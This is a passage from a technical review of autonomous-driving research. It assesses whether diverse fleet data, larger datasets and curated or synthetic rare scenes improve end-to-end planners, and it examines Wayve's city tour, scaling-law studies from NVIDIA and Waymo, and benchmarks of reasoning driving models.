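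At 25 miles per hour, those 500 hours amount to 12,500 miles. A situation that occurs once per million miles would have about a 1% chance of appearing even once in that distance, so the 40-fold gain almost certainly did not come from experience of such situations.

An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) says the model was trained on millions of hours of data in total, so the American data was a tiny share. Waymo, which began driverless service in American cities years earlier, also collects some local data but uses it differently. In London, its staff first drove the cars by hand for tens of thousands of miles, and the company then trained the system in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). This resembles NOMAD's practice in a simulated Singapore, except that Waymo began with real drives through the city.

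Wayve's clearest claim for variety comes from Germany, the next country. A model trained on British and American data performed three times better on arrival in Germany than the British model had on arrival in the United States. EV Magazine presents this as proof that more diverse data leads to better generalisation. But Germans also drive on the right, which the model had already learned to do in America. That alone could explain much of the gain, and so could any improvement Wayve made to the model in the meantime. On the same metric, a model three times better would still be about 13 times worse than at home.

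Wayve's other evidence comes from training loss. Models trained on British and American data together had lower loss in every region, including Germany, than models trained on less varied data. Autonomous Vehicle International similarly reports that training on data from all three countries beat training on local data alone in each country. The mixed datasets were also larger unless Wayve matched the hours of data, and neither account indicates that it did. If the hours did match, the lower loss in Germany would be good evidence for premise 2, because neither the British and American models nor the ones they were compared with had trained on German data.

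Japan drives on the left, as Britain does, so the model did not have to learn to drive on the other side of the road. EVMagz adds that the local data behind the doubling in performance there made up only 1% of the training set. Wayve's later global model, with 2% Japanese data, improved by 275% in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in the UK. It seems unlikely that a 2% share of Japanese driving more than doubled performance in Britain, so the gains outside Japan are weak evidence that every country's data helps everywhere. More data of other kinds or a better model probably produced most of the improvement, and Japanese data best explains the extra gain in Japan.

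Changing the vehicle had a similar effect to changing the country. EV Magazine reports an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data from a new type of car. Cameras mounted at a different height, or brakes that respond differently, also create a distribution shift, which a developer can miss no matter how many cities it drives in. A company that measures variety only by the number of cities may neglect these other differences.

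### The 500-city tour

Wayve's best-known evidence is its AI-500 Roadshow, a plan to drive a single model in 500 cities by the end of 2025 without retraining it for any of them. In its February 2026 funding announcement, also published by the investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve put the total above 500 but claimed only that it did no fine-tuning for each city. Press reports have gone further; City AM's *Wayve*, for example, describes the company as testing in all 500 cities "without first collecting local data".

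Wayve's own breakdown of the first 90 cities contradicts that. According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), 14% of them, or about 13 cities, were absent from the training data. Wayve had a little data from partners for another 47%, and its test cars had already driven in the rest, including its home city, London. The published breakdown covers only those 90 cities, but if the later ones had a similar mix, about 70 of the 500 were new to the model.

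A place labelled "no data" can be part of a city where the company already collects training data. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025) gives Minato as an example of a city without prior data. Minato is a ward in central Tokyo, and Tokyo is one of the four places where Wayve's fleet collects training data. A drive in Minato therefore tests the system on new streets in a city that supplies training data, much like the disjoint split of NAVSIM.

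By June 2025 the tour had covered more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve's page describes all of this driving as "supervised" and gives no rate of interventions or collisions. This is the most serious gap in the evidence. A car can complete a drive in almost any city if its human supervisor takes over often enough, so a claim to have driven in 500 cities is informative only with the number of takeovers.

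Even without a single takeover, the drives would have proved less than a reader might expect from the number of cities. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, driving that far without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, that takeovers were needed less than once every 83,000 miles. If the 13 new cities had their proportional share of the hours, the figure for them would be once every 12,000 miles. Either rate would be impressive for an unfamiliar city, but the events that decide whether a car is safe without a driver are far rarer.

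The most useful thing Wayve could publish is the takeover rate for each of its three groups of cities. If the rate were about the same in cities with no data, a little data and plenty of data, that would be strong evidence that varied data from other cities can replace local data. A steep fall from the first group to the last would strongly support collecting data in every new city. Wayve must already have these numbers or could easily work them out.

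Wayve's customers can see more of its system than outsiders can, but at least one is still undecided. Nissan plans to use the system in a people carrier in Japan during the year to March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls it the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", so the company is assessing its safety closely before the launch, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

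A supervisor's presence doesn't prove that the system needs one. The rides Wayve launched with Uber in London in September were also supervised (Wayve, 2026), but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars' private-hire licence legally requires a human driver. On the roadshow, the supervisor had to act in at least one documented case. *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (Tech Brew, 2025) describes a reporter's ride along a preplanned 20-minute route through Detroit. The car correctly waited for a cyclist who was about to cross. Then, at a junction beside roadworks, a construction worker gestured to tell the car how to proceed, and the safety operator gestured back, took the controls and drove through.

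One takeover on one ride doesn't show how often this happens. But Wayve's marketing director told the same reporter that the model learns to predict pedestrians from "millions and millions of examples", and people who direct traffic by hand are much rarer than people who cross the road. The worker in Detroit is a similar case to the police officer at the red light. By that time the model had been trained on data from three continents, and a person still had to interpret the gesture.

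## How error falls as driving datasets grow

A developer could respond to the Detroit episode by saying that the model just needed more data. Premise 4 is that more data improves the model fast enough, so it depends on how quickly error falls as the dataset grows. Several companies have now measured this on datasets far larger than nuScenes or nuPlan, but they mostly measured path error rather than failures.

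*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study on this scale. The team, which included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained a planner on up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. In open-loop tests, the average path error followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so doubling the data cuts the error by 12%, and halving the error takes 40 times the data. The fitted curve had no floor, but a floor is hard to detect until the error gets close to it.

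### NVIDIA's curve and its floor

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did find an error floor. Working at NVIDIA with recordings from more than ten countries, they trained on ten datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. To keep test streets out of training, they divided the map into cells about 50 m across, linked drives that passed through the same cell, and put each linked cluster entirely into training, validation or testing. The larger training sets probably covered more places as well as more hours, so the curve shows the combined effect of both.

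The network was simple. It received one image from a front camera, the car's current motion, and an instruction such as an upcoming turn, and it produced a path for the next three seconds. The main measure was the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the end of those three seconds. With *x* for the hours of training data, and the error scaled so that its highest value is 1, the fitted curve is

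$$E(x)=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

At 8,192 hours, the second term has shrunk to 0.038 and the total is 0.581. Doubling the data again would remove 24% of the second term but only 1.6% of the total. Unlimited data would remove all of the second term, which is 6.6% of the total, and lower the error from 0.91 metres to about 0.85.

| Further cut in error | Additional hours | Total, as a multiple of 8,192 hours |
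|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 29,000 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 273,000 | 34 |
| More than 6.6% | No amount is enough | – |

A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would record 273,000 hours in about a year. A large company could afford that, but 5% is a small gain for the expense.

These forecasts are uncertain, and the real requirements may be higher. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. The estimated floor also rose as they added data, from zero with the five smallest datasets to 0.81 m with the eight smallest and about 0.85 m with all ten. The exponent depends heavily on the floor. It was −0.13 in the fit without a floor and −0.35 in the fit to eight datasets. NVIDIA's exponent of −0.396 therefore doesn't mean that its planner improved faster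 than Li Auto's.

The estimated benefit of more data also depends on how error is measured. Naumann and colleagues also counted how often the planned path ended more than 2 m from the recorded one. The fitted curve for this miss rate implies that about 13% further improvement is possible with more data, twice as much as the curve for distance.

### A larger network needs less data

The floor in NVIDIA's curve is partly due to the size of the network. Naumann and colleagues replaced the network's image-processing part, which had 11 million parameters, with a 24-million-parameter version. The larger network needed about 3,000 hours of data to reach the error that the smaller one reached with 8,192 hours. A developer who trusted the first curve might have spent a year collecting data when a larger network would have helped more.

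Part of the error floor probably reflects differences between safe choices rather than driving faults. A person approaching a junction may safely brake a little earlier or later. A single image doesn't show which the driver chose, so a network that must predict one path from that image will always have some error when compared with the recording.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, examines how much larger the network should be as the dataset grows. It uses 447,000 hours of manual driving, more than 50 times NVIDIA's largest set. The models receive five seconds of tracked positions for nearby road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights, but no camera images. They predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the movements that actually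 happened.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. At each level, a larger model had to train on fewer examples, so there was an optimal balance between model size and data. The optimal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the optimal number of examples as compute to the power 0.44. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a model about four times larger and nearly three times as many examples. The team summarises this as growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the data. Collecting more data without enlarging the model, as in NVIDIA's first curve, is an inefficient way to improve.

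Even with the best compromise at every level, a power law with a floor fitted Waymo's losses better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the floor reflects the real unpredictability of traffic. They mainly suspect the limited size of the dataset, the heavy overlap between training examples cut from the same recording, and the simplified description of each scene. Limited size is a slightly surprising explanation for a dataset this large, but the models trained on it several times over, and repeated examples may help less than new ones.

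*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found, across more than 200 training runs, that repeated data worked as well as fresh data for training models that generate driving videos. The researchers suggest this is because their method adds new random noise to each video on every pass. These models predict images and don't drive, so the finding may not apply to planners.

How much a network gains from more data can also depend on what it is trained to predict. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, argue that a recorded path of a few points gives a large network too little feedback. They trained such a network on 70 million frames to predict future camera images as well as actions, and it gained more from additional data than the same kind of network trained on actions alone. They tested this on only 100 difficult scenarios from their own collection, but the idea is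 reasonable because every image contains far more information than a path.

The largest dataset with separate test regions is in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced an NVIDIA driving model and used 80,000 hours of driving data from over 1,700 cities in 25 countries. In one experiment, the developers trained a version with 0.5 billion parameters on up to 2 million video segments. The model proposed six paths for each test scene, and the score was the error of the closest one. Increasing the training set from 500,000 to 2 million segments reduced that error by 0.7%, from 0.880 to 0.874 m. However, the developers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each segment a quarter as often in the larger set. In a separate experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had 11% less error than the small one on the same data. The 0.7% gain is therefore weak evidence of how much four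 times the data would help a larger model with more training.

### Lane keeping, lane changes and turns

About 92% of NVIDIA's data shows a car keeping its lane, so the overall curve mostly describes lane keeping. Naumann and colleagues also fitted separate curves for each manoeuvre. The third and fourth columns below come from those curves.

| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Fall in error from 16 to 8,192 hours | Most that further data could remove | Error at 8,192 hours | Hours the larger network needed for that error |
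|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 42% | 6% | 0.88 m | 2,970 |
| Turns | 5.2% | 41% | 3% | 1.73 m | 2,597 |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 30% | 6% | 1.54 m | 1,815 |

Lane changes, the least common manoeuvre, improved least as the data grew and benefited most from the larger network. One explanation is that a small network uses most of its capacity for lane keeping, which dominates the average loss. But lane changes also depend on traffic beside and behind the car, which a front camera can't show however many hours it records. In a test on 512 hours of data, adding left and right cameras cut the error by 4% to 5% for lane changes and turns but made almost no difference to lane keeping.

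None of these manoeuvres is rare by the standards of the long tail. Naumann and colleagues excluded corner cases because finding them would have required subjective definitions and special labelling. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the best-known curve in the field does not directly measure the failures that premise 4 is about.

### Gains in simulated driving

In early closed-loop tests, reducing path error improved driving less than expected. Zheng and colleagues tested their planners in 100 simulated scenes rebuilt from real recordings. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. The researchers suspect that once the planned path is nearly right, small corrections to it seldom affect safety.

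In simulation, NVIDIA's planners stopped improving with much less data. Naumann and colleagues ran them on two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far each car drove before it left the road. The distance grew as training data increased to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, although path error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Enlarging the planning component didn't help, nor did altering the training images to resemble the simulator's. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, which more recordings of competent driving do little to fix.

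Baniodeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of failures in simulated driving fell steadily towards a constant as training compute increased, much as the loss did. They adapted their models to follow a route and ran each one through 30-second scenarios. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision, or if it made far more or far less progress than the human driver had.

They suggest that earlier studies missed this link because they compared models with different designs, whereas Waymo varied only the scale. This may be right about benchmark comparisons, but it doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau, where the design stayed the same and only the data grew. Other differences between the two studies are more likely causes:

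- NVIDIA's network had to interpret artificial camera images after training on real ones. Waymo's models received positions and road lines in both training and simulation, so the look of the simulator didn't matter.
- NVIDIA's network produced one path from one moment. Waymo's models used five seconds of history, sampled 128 possible paths at every step and chose one close to the others that also made good progress.
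- NVIDIA increased the data for a network of fixed size, while Waymo increased model size and data together.
- Leaving an almost empty highway tests recovery from small steering errors. Most of Waymo's scenarios involve other traffic, and a car can fail one just by being too slow.

The second difference has some experimental support. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of planner on Bench2Drive. A single-answer planner tends towards the average of the recorded choices. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path leads straight into it. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible path, so it can choose one side. The single-answer planner was slightly better with little data, but its gains slowed after about 8,000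 training scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest training set.

Holtz and colleagues also reduced the planner's detailed grid of its surroundings to a much coarser one. The share of successful routes rose from 36% to 57%, but the average path error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 m, so a developer who tracked only path error would have missed the improvement. They think the detailed grid had let the planner rely on irrelevant landmarks, which is another case of causal confusion.

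So more data can improve closed-loop performance, and a plateau is not inevitable. But neither positive result establishes premise 4. Waymo's count combines collisions with poor progress, so some of its fall may come from cars that better match human speed. The count also tracks compute, which makes it unclear how much the data contributed. In Holtz and colleagues' training data, every route contains a chosen scenario, such as an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, and scenarios that are rare on real roads appear often. A fleet recording ordinary traffic would collect such examples much more slowly.

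### How an average can hide the rarest cases

Suppose a developer tests a planner on a million scenes. On the 999,000 ordinary ones, its failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data. The other 1,000, the rarest 0.1%, are so unusual that the planner fails half of them however much data it trains on.

| Training data | Failures in ordinary scenes | Failures in rare scenes | Overall failure rate | Rare scenes' share of failures |
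|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 19,980 | 500 | 2.05% | 2% |
| 100 times as much | 1,998 | 500 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 10,000 times as much | 200 | 500 | 0.07% | 71% |

The first hundredfold increase in data cuts the overall failure rate by 88%, even though the planner doesn't improve at all in the rare scenes. By the last row, those scenes cause most of the failures. A curve fitted to the overall rate would level off at 0.05%, entirely because of failures in rare scenes, but early results would give little sign of this.

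Average path error is even less sensitive to rare scenes. If one scene in a thousand has an error of 5 m, those scenes add 5 mm to the average. NVIDIA's average error was 912 mm, so eliminating the error in all of them would lower the average by about 0.5%, less than the gain expected from 4,000 more hours of ordinary driving. NVIDIA's limit of 6.6% is therefore not a limit on how much safer a car could become.

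Zheng and colleagues came closer to measuring this by looking at uncommon types of scenario separately. One was merging from a side road onto a main road, which made up only 643 of 2 million demonstrations. Raising that number to 2,569 while keeping the total constant cut the path error for such merges by about a quarter. Growing the whole dataset fourfold would have supplied about as many examples, but it would have required 6 million extra demonstrations instead of fewer than 2,000. How quickly a known weakness improves therefore depends much more on which data a developer adds than on the total.

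They also found that more data brought some improvement in scenarios the model had never trained on. They removed two types of scenario from training, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations had a clearly larger error in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations the gap had mostly closed, apparently because the model combined highway driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles at low speed. This is good evidence for the kind of generalisation that Wayve's Kendall hopes for. However, both of those skills were common in training, and the test was open-loop.

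In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation models on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data, about 200 hours in total, and tested them in simulation. Driving improved up to about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. The team also looked for signs that the networks had learned to anticipate danger. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read from a network's internal activity where it predicted another vehicle would be a few seconds later.

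Networks trained on more data were better at ignoring distant vehicles that didn't matter, but they still didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. In episodes that ended in a collision, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Earlier recognition could plausibly have helped, because when the researchers altered a network's internal prediction of another vehicle, the network changed its own planned path appropriately in 36 of 59 cases.

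The collision analysis includes only episodes in which the car crashed, so one would expect to find late recognition even if the model recognises most dangers early. A stronger test would compare these crashes with similar encounters that ended without one, and check whether recognition comes earlier in both groups as the training data grows.

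## Performance on rare situations and the data that improves it

Premise 3 is that gains in average performance carry over to rare situations. Average error mostly reflects ordinary scenes, so a direct test of this premise requires enough rare scenes to compare planners. These scenes are hard to collect and to learn from because ordinary driving seldom produces them.

### How Waymo finds and scores rare scenes

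*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset of 4,021 20-second segments from Waymo's driving logs, in 11 categories that include construction zones, cyclists, debris and emergency vehicles. The team searched the logs using rules based on automatic labels for objects, lanes and movements, and used a multimodal language model to find particular unusual objects. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of these, which left 0.03% of the original miles.

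That 0.03% is the combined frequency of all the categories. If each situation lasts 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour, a car encounters one about every 430 miles, so many American drivers would encounter a couple each month. Some types within the dataset must be much rarer, but a typical scene is far more common than Koopman's surprises, which occur once per million miles. The search also finds only what its rules and labels can describe, so it leaves out a scene if the detector missed the hazard and nobody thought to look for it.

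Human raters mark the moment in each segment when the critical event first becomes visible. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

The Rater Feedback Score, or RFS, compares a planner's path with these three. Let *s* be the rating of one of them, and *d* the planner's distance from it divided by the distance allowed, using whichever is larger, the sideways or the lengthways value. The planner earns

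$$s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

and keeps the highest result of the three. At speeds above about 25 miles per hour, the allowed distance is 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. The evaluator averages the two moments and raises any result below 4 to 4. Suppose a plan stays close to a path rated 9 for three seconds but is 2.25 m to one side of it after five. It earns 9 at the first moment and 5.1 at the second, for a score of 7.0.

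RFS is fairer than measuring distance to one recorded path, because a planner can earn full marks for passing an obstacle on either side. Among 19 early submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between displacement error and RFS. But the tolerance is wide enough that a plan could pass a metre closer to a cyclist than the raters' path, hit the cyclist and still earn full marks. A wrong turn and a crash can also both receive the minimum of 4, so the score doesn't show how bad a failure is. An average of 8.1 could mean that 18% of plans got the minimum and the rest averaged 9, or that 9% did and the rest averaged 8.5.

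### Do better averages help in the hardest scenes?

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published score on Waymo's hidden test set, 8.135, using NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.110 with a much smaller planner that has no language model. The best entry that Xu and colleagues described in 2025 scored 7.986. The test set has 1,505 segments, so if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, and the order of the top two could easily be chance.

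It is harder to say how far these planners are from human drivers, because Xu and colleagues don't report what the drivers in the recordings would score. A planner that always matched the best-rated path would score between 6 and 10, probably towards the upper end because the best paths mostly have high ratings. The gap on this test is therefore at most 1.9 points and could be much smaller.

One category, Spotlight, contains scenes that people picked as especially challenging. *DriveMA* (2026) lists Spotlight scores for several planners, including the smaller of the two models it introduces.

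| Planner | RFS, all categories | RFS, Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 6.670 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 6.654 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 |
| DriveMA, smaller model | 8.060 | 7.251 |

Every planner does worse on Spotlight than on average. The best planner overall is also the best on Spotlight, so gains carry over to some extent, but not reliably. DiffusionLTF beats Swin-Trajectory by 0.17 points overall but trails it by 0.26 on Spotlight. Training DiffusionLTF on three datasets besides WOD-E2E, one simulated and another also from Waymo, didn't prevent this. The planners also differ in design, and the gaps are uncertain because a category has only about 137 test segments on average.

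The table compares rare scenes with harder rare scenes. GGDriver is more informative about the step from ordinary driving to rare scenes. It builds on DrivoR, the planner that Löwens and colleagues tested with memories in place of cameras. GGDriver proposes paths from a coarse view of the scene, then chooses one after examining in full detail the parts of the image that each path would cross. Sun and colleagues report that this raised the NAVSIM score by 1.1 points and RFS by 0.33, so a better design can help in both kinds of scene. However, they trained a separate model for each benchmark, so the result doesn't show that learning from ordinary driving prepares a planner for rare events.

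### Models that reason before they drive

Many developers hope that a *vision-language model*, a network pretrained on large amounts of images and text, will have learned enough about the world to handle situations missing from driving data. For example, the driving data may not include a fallen power line on the road, but the pretraining text probably describes one. A *reasoning model* also writes out a description of the scene and its planned action before it plans a path.

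Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They used KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and reserved 400 for testing. The scenarios include accidents, road closures, construction zones and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. "Rare" is a loose term here, because the scenarios also include night driving, which is uncommon in nuScenes, and some ordinary junctions.

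A plan can score 10 points for matching the expert driver's path, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the navigation instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. Most plans that match none of the reference paths receive 3.5. The correlation with closed-loop driving scores in simulation is 0.59 for this score and −0.45 for path error, which should correlate negatively because lower error is better.

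NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had the highest average score, 5.06, but its median was only 3.5, the score for a plan that matches none of the reference paths. The expert's own path is one of those references and should score 10, so the gap to human driving is large. Wagner and colleagues also reduced the expert's driving to simple steering and acceleration commands and ran them through a basic model of the car's motion. That version scored 5.93, which is a limit on what such coarse commands can achieve and understates how well the human drove.

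They conclude that reasoning models generalise better to these scenarios than models without reasoning. The evidence is mixed. Alpamayo 2 and two other reasoning models beat all three conventional models, whose scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.52. The fourth reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, which is within that range. The models also differ in training data. NVIDIA trained an earlier Alpamayo on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, whereas UniAD, which scored 3.29, was trained on the few hours in nuScenes. Large and varied training data could explain much of the difference in scores.

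The results from general-purpose models are better evidence that broad knowledge helps. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05, even though they received only one front-camera image and had no additional training on driving. Both outscored all three conventional driving models, which received images from every direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.57, about the same as the best of those three. Flash and Haiku are smaller than their makers' best models, so the results may understate how much general knowledge can help.

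The models' planned paths often didn't match the actions they had described in writing. Wagner and colleagues extracted four intended actions from each text, one for steering and one for acceleration in each of two periods, and compared them with the planned path. All four agreed in only 3% to 50% of the 400 test scenarios, depending on the model, and in 14% for Alpamayo 2. This is a strict standard, since a single mismatch counts as disagreement. Individual actions agreed 50% to 77% of the time.

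When a model's written actions disagreed with its planned path, the written actions were usually better. The team used the same motion model to turn the written actions into paths, and in eight of the ten models these were better than the original paths in 60% to 86% of disagreements, excluding ties. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as good planners that convert decisions into paths poorly. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from tuning, because the team tuned the motion model on expert driving from KITScenes and the models had no such training. In the two Alpamayo models, the best planners of the ten, the original path was better more often.

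Removing the written reasoning barely changed the models' scores. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.10 without it and 5.06 with it, and none of the other three models' scores in this test changed by more than 0.16. The Alpamayo models also still planned mostly sensible paths when the researchers made the text nonsensical. So the written reasoning can't be the main reason these models handle rare scenes better than older planners.

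Seo and Joa found a somewhat larger effect in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives in 3D and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. They adjusted how strongly Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning influenced its path. Over 300 scenes, with one attempt at each, the car passed 243 with the reasoning removed, 252 with the normal setting, and 262 when a small added network chose the strength at each step. At-fault collisions fell from 21 to 13 to 7. The differences between neighbouring results could be due to chance, but the drop from 21 collisions to 7 is less likely to be. Reasoning seems to help a little when the model can discount it, and Seo and Joa give examples in which following it fully made the plan worse.

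### Random, selected and synthetic data

Developers can also give the model better examples by recording more random driving, searching existing logs for rare scenes, or generating scenes artificially. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of all three by further training the Alpamayo R1 model and testing it in AlpaSim.

OpenLongTail makes synthetic data from real recordings of rare events. Alpamayo needs several camera views, but many of these recordings come from a single dashcam, so OpenLongTail estimates how the car moved and generates the missing side and rear views. The hazard in front of the car, such as an animal or a fallen load, therefore comes from real footage.

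Every version with additional training received 10,000 randomly chosen driving examples. Some also received rare scenes from an NVIDIA dataset, with either real or synthetic side views, and two received Waymo's rare scenes as well. Each cell below gives the driving score (higher is better), followed by the number of collisions.

| Additional training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
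|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 (5 of 7) | 0.534 (1 of 2) | 0.575 (3 of 6) | 0.683 (1 of 2) | 0.534 (10 of 17) |
| Random driving | 0.659 (2 of 8) | 0.670 (0 of 2) | 0.733 (0 of 6) | 0.936 (0 of 2) | 0.716 (2 of 18) |
| Random and NVIDIA rare scenes, real views | 0.743 (0 of 8) | 0.688 (0 of 2) | 0.758 (0 of 6) | 0.938 (0 of 2) | 0.764 (0 of 18) |
| Random and NVIDIA rare scenes, synthetic views | 0.747 (0 of 8) | 0.662 (0 of 2) | 0.717 (0 of 6) | 0.935 (0 of 2) | 0.748 (0 of 18) |
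| The same plus Waymo, real views | 0.691 (1 of 8) | 0.691 (0 of 2) | 0.735 (0 of 6) | 0.958 (0 of 2) | 0.736 (1 of 18) |
| The same plus Waymo, synthetic views | 0.699 (1 of 8) | 0.689 (0 of 2) | 0.765 (0 of 6) | 0.950 (0 of 2) | 0.748 (1 of 18) |

Liu and colleagues describe a test of 53 events with two runs each, but the percentages they report fit only 17 or 18 results per model. The counts in the table are inferred from these percentages, and averages weighted by those counts match the published averages. A 50% collision rate for cyclists therefore probably means one collision in two attempts.

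Training on random driving made by far the largest difference, cutting the collision rate from 59% to 11%. This directly supports premise 3, since mostly ordinary examples improved driving in rare scenes. But Alpamayo R1 had already trained on far more driving than that, so another 10,000 examples probably adapted it to the conditions of this test rather than teaching it much about driving in general. Adding the selected rare scenes then eliminated the last two collisions. This is encouraging, but a difference of two collisions in 18 attempts could easily be due to chance, and a model with no collisions in 18 could still have a true rate of 15%. No version received an equal amount of extra random driving in place of the rare scenes, so the effect of selection also can't be separated from the effect of quantity.

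The Waymo scenes are relevant to premise 2 because they add recordings from other places. Used together with synthetic views, they raised the score for uncommon vehicles, cyclists and work zones but lowered it for complex intersections, leaving the average unchanged. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a poor match between the datasets. NVIDIA's rare scenes contained 671 cases in which cones, closures or missing markings changed the usual route through an intersection, compared with 52 in Waymo's. They also included 62 cases of a worker or police officer directing traffic, while Waymo's had none.

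This explanation is reasonable for intersections, where the score also fell with real views. It doesn't fit uncommon vehicles, where adding Waymo's scenes raised the score with synthetic views but lowered it with real ones. The counts are more useful than the scores because they show that a dataset can come from many American cities, focus on unusual events and still contain no example of an officer waving traffic through. The NVIDIA examples show that a developer can find such cases by searching a large enough collection.

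Searching driving logs for a rare situation fails when they contain almost no examples of it. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked at trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide nearly the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. At that rate, recording 500 real clips would take tens of millions of hours.

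The team instead adapted a video generator to the few clips it had, mixing them equally with ordinary driving clips so that the generator kept its other abilities. The generator then produced 500 ten-second clips of such trucks in varied settings. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1 of the 99 labelled trucks in the test images, a recall of 1.0%. With the 500 synthetic clips added to the training data, it found 69, or 69.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

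Adding 1% more data thus nearly solved a problem that vast amounts of ordinary driving data had not. But the 99 labels mark positions in individual frames, and because so few real clips were available, they probably show only a handful of trucks. It is also unclear whether Cheng and colleagues kept the test clips separate from the clips used to teach the generator what the truck looks like. If they didn't, the result partly measures recognition of the same vehicles. The experiment covers only one type of object and doesn't test driving, and the developer had to know about the failure before generating the data to fix it.

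Training on selected scenes doesn't always produce such large gains. Xu and colleagues trained a planner built on Google's Gemini model and tested it on a separate set of rare scenes. Further training on Waymo's 2,037 rare segments raised its RFS from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several paths at test time brought it to 7.39. The tree truck was a single, clearly defined problem, so it was easier to fix than the mixture of problems in Waymo's 11 categories.

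### Additional training can erase earlier abilities

Training on driving data can also damage the general knowledge that makes a vision-language model attractive. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fidelity Driving Bench to measure this loss, known as catastrophic forgetting. The team chose the benchmark's 1,000 images of unusual scenes by scoring how rarely each object appears across 15 data sources, then checking the results by hand. The model being tested lists the important objects in an image, and a language model judges how many it noticed.

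Published driving models kept between 30% and 74% of the ability of the general models they started from. RecogDrive, the best of them, identified 41.3% of the important objects, down from 55.2% before its driving training. The same training raised its score on traffic questions from 42.4 to 45.5. A developer who checked only the traffic score would have missed the loss in object identification, which is how premise 3 can fail.

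The test may count an object as missed when the model detected it but left it out of its answer. Driving data trains a model to describe traffic lights and lead vehicles, and a shorter answer would lower the score even if perception were intact. Mao and colleagues show examples in which a driving model overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original version had recognised, and then planned an unsafe path. They don't measure how often the loss of recall leads to worse driving.

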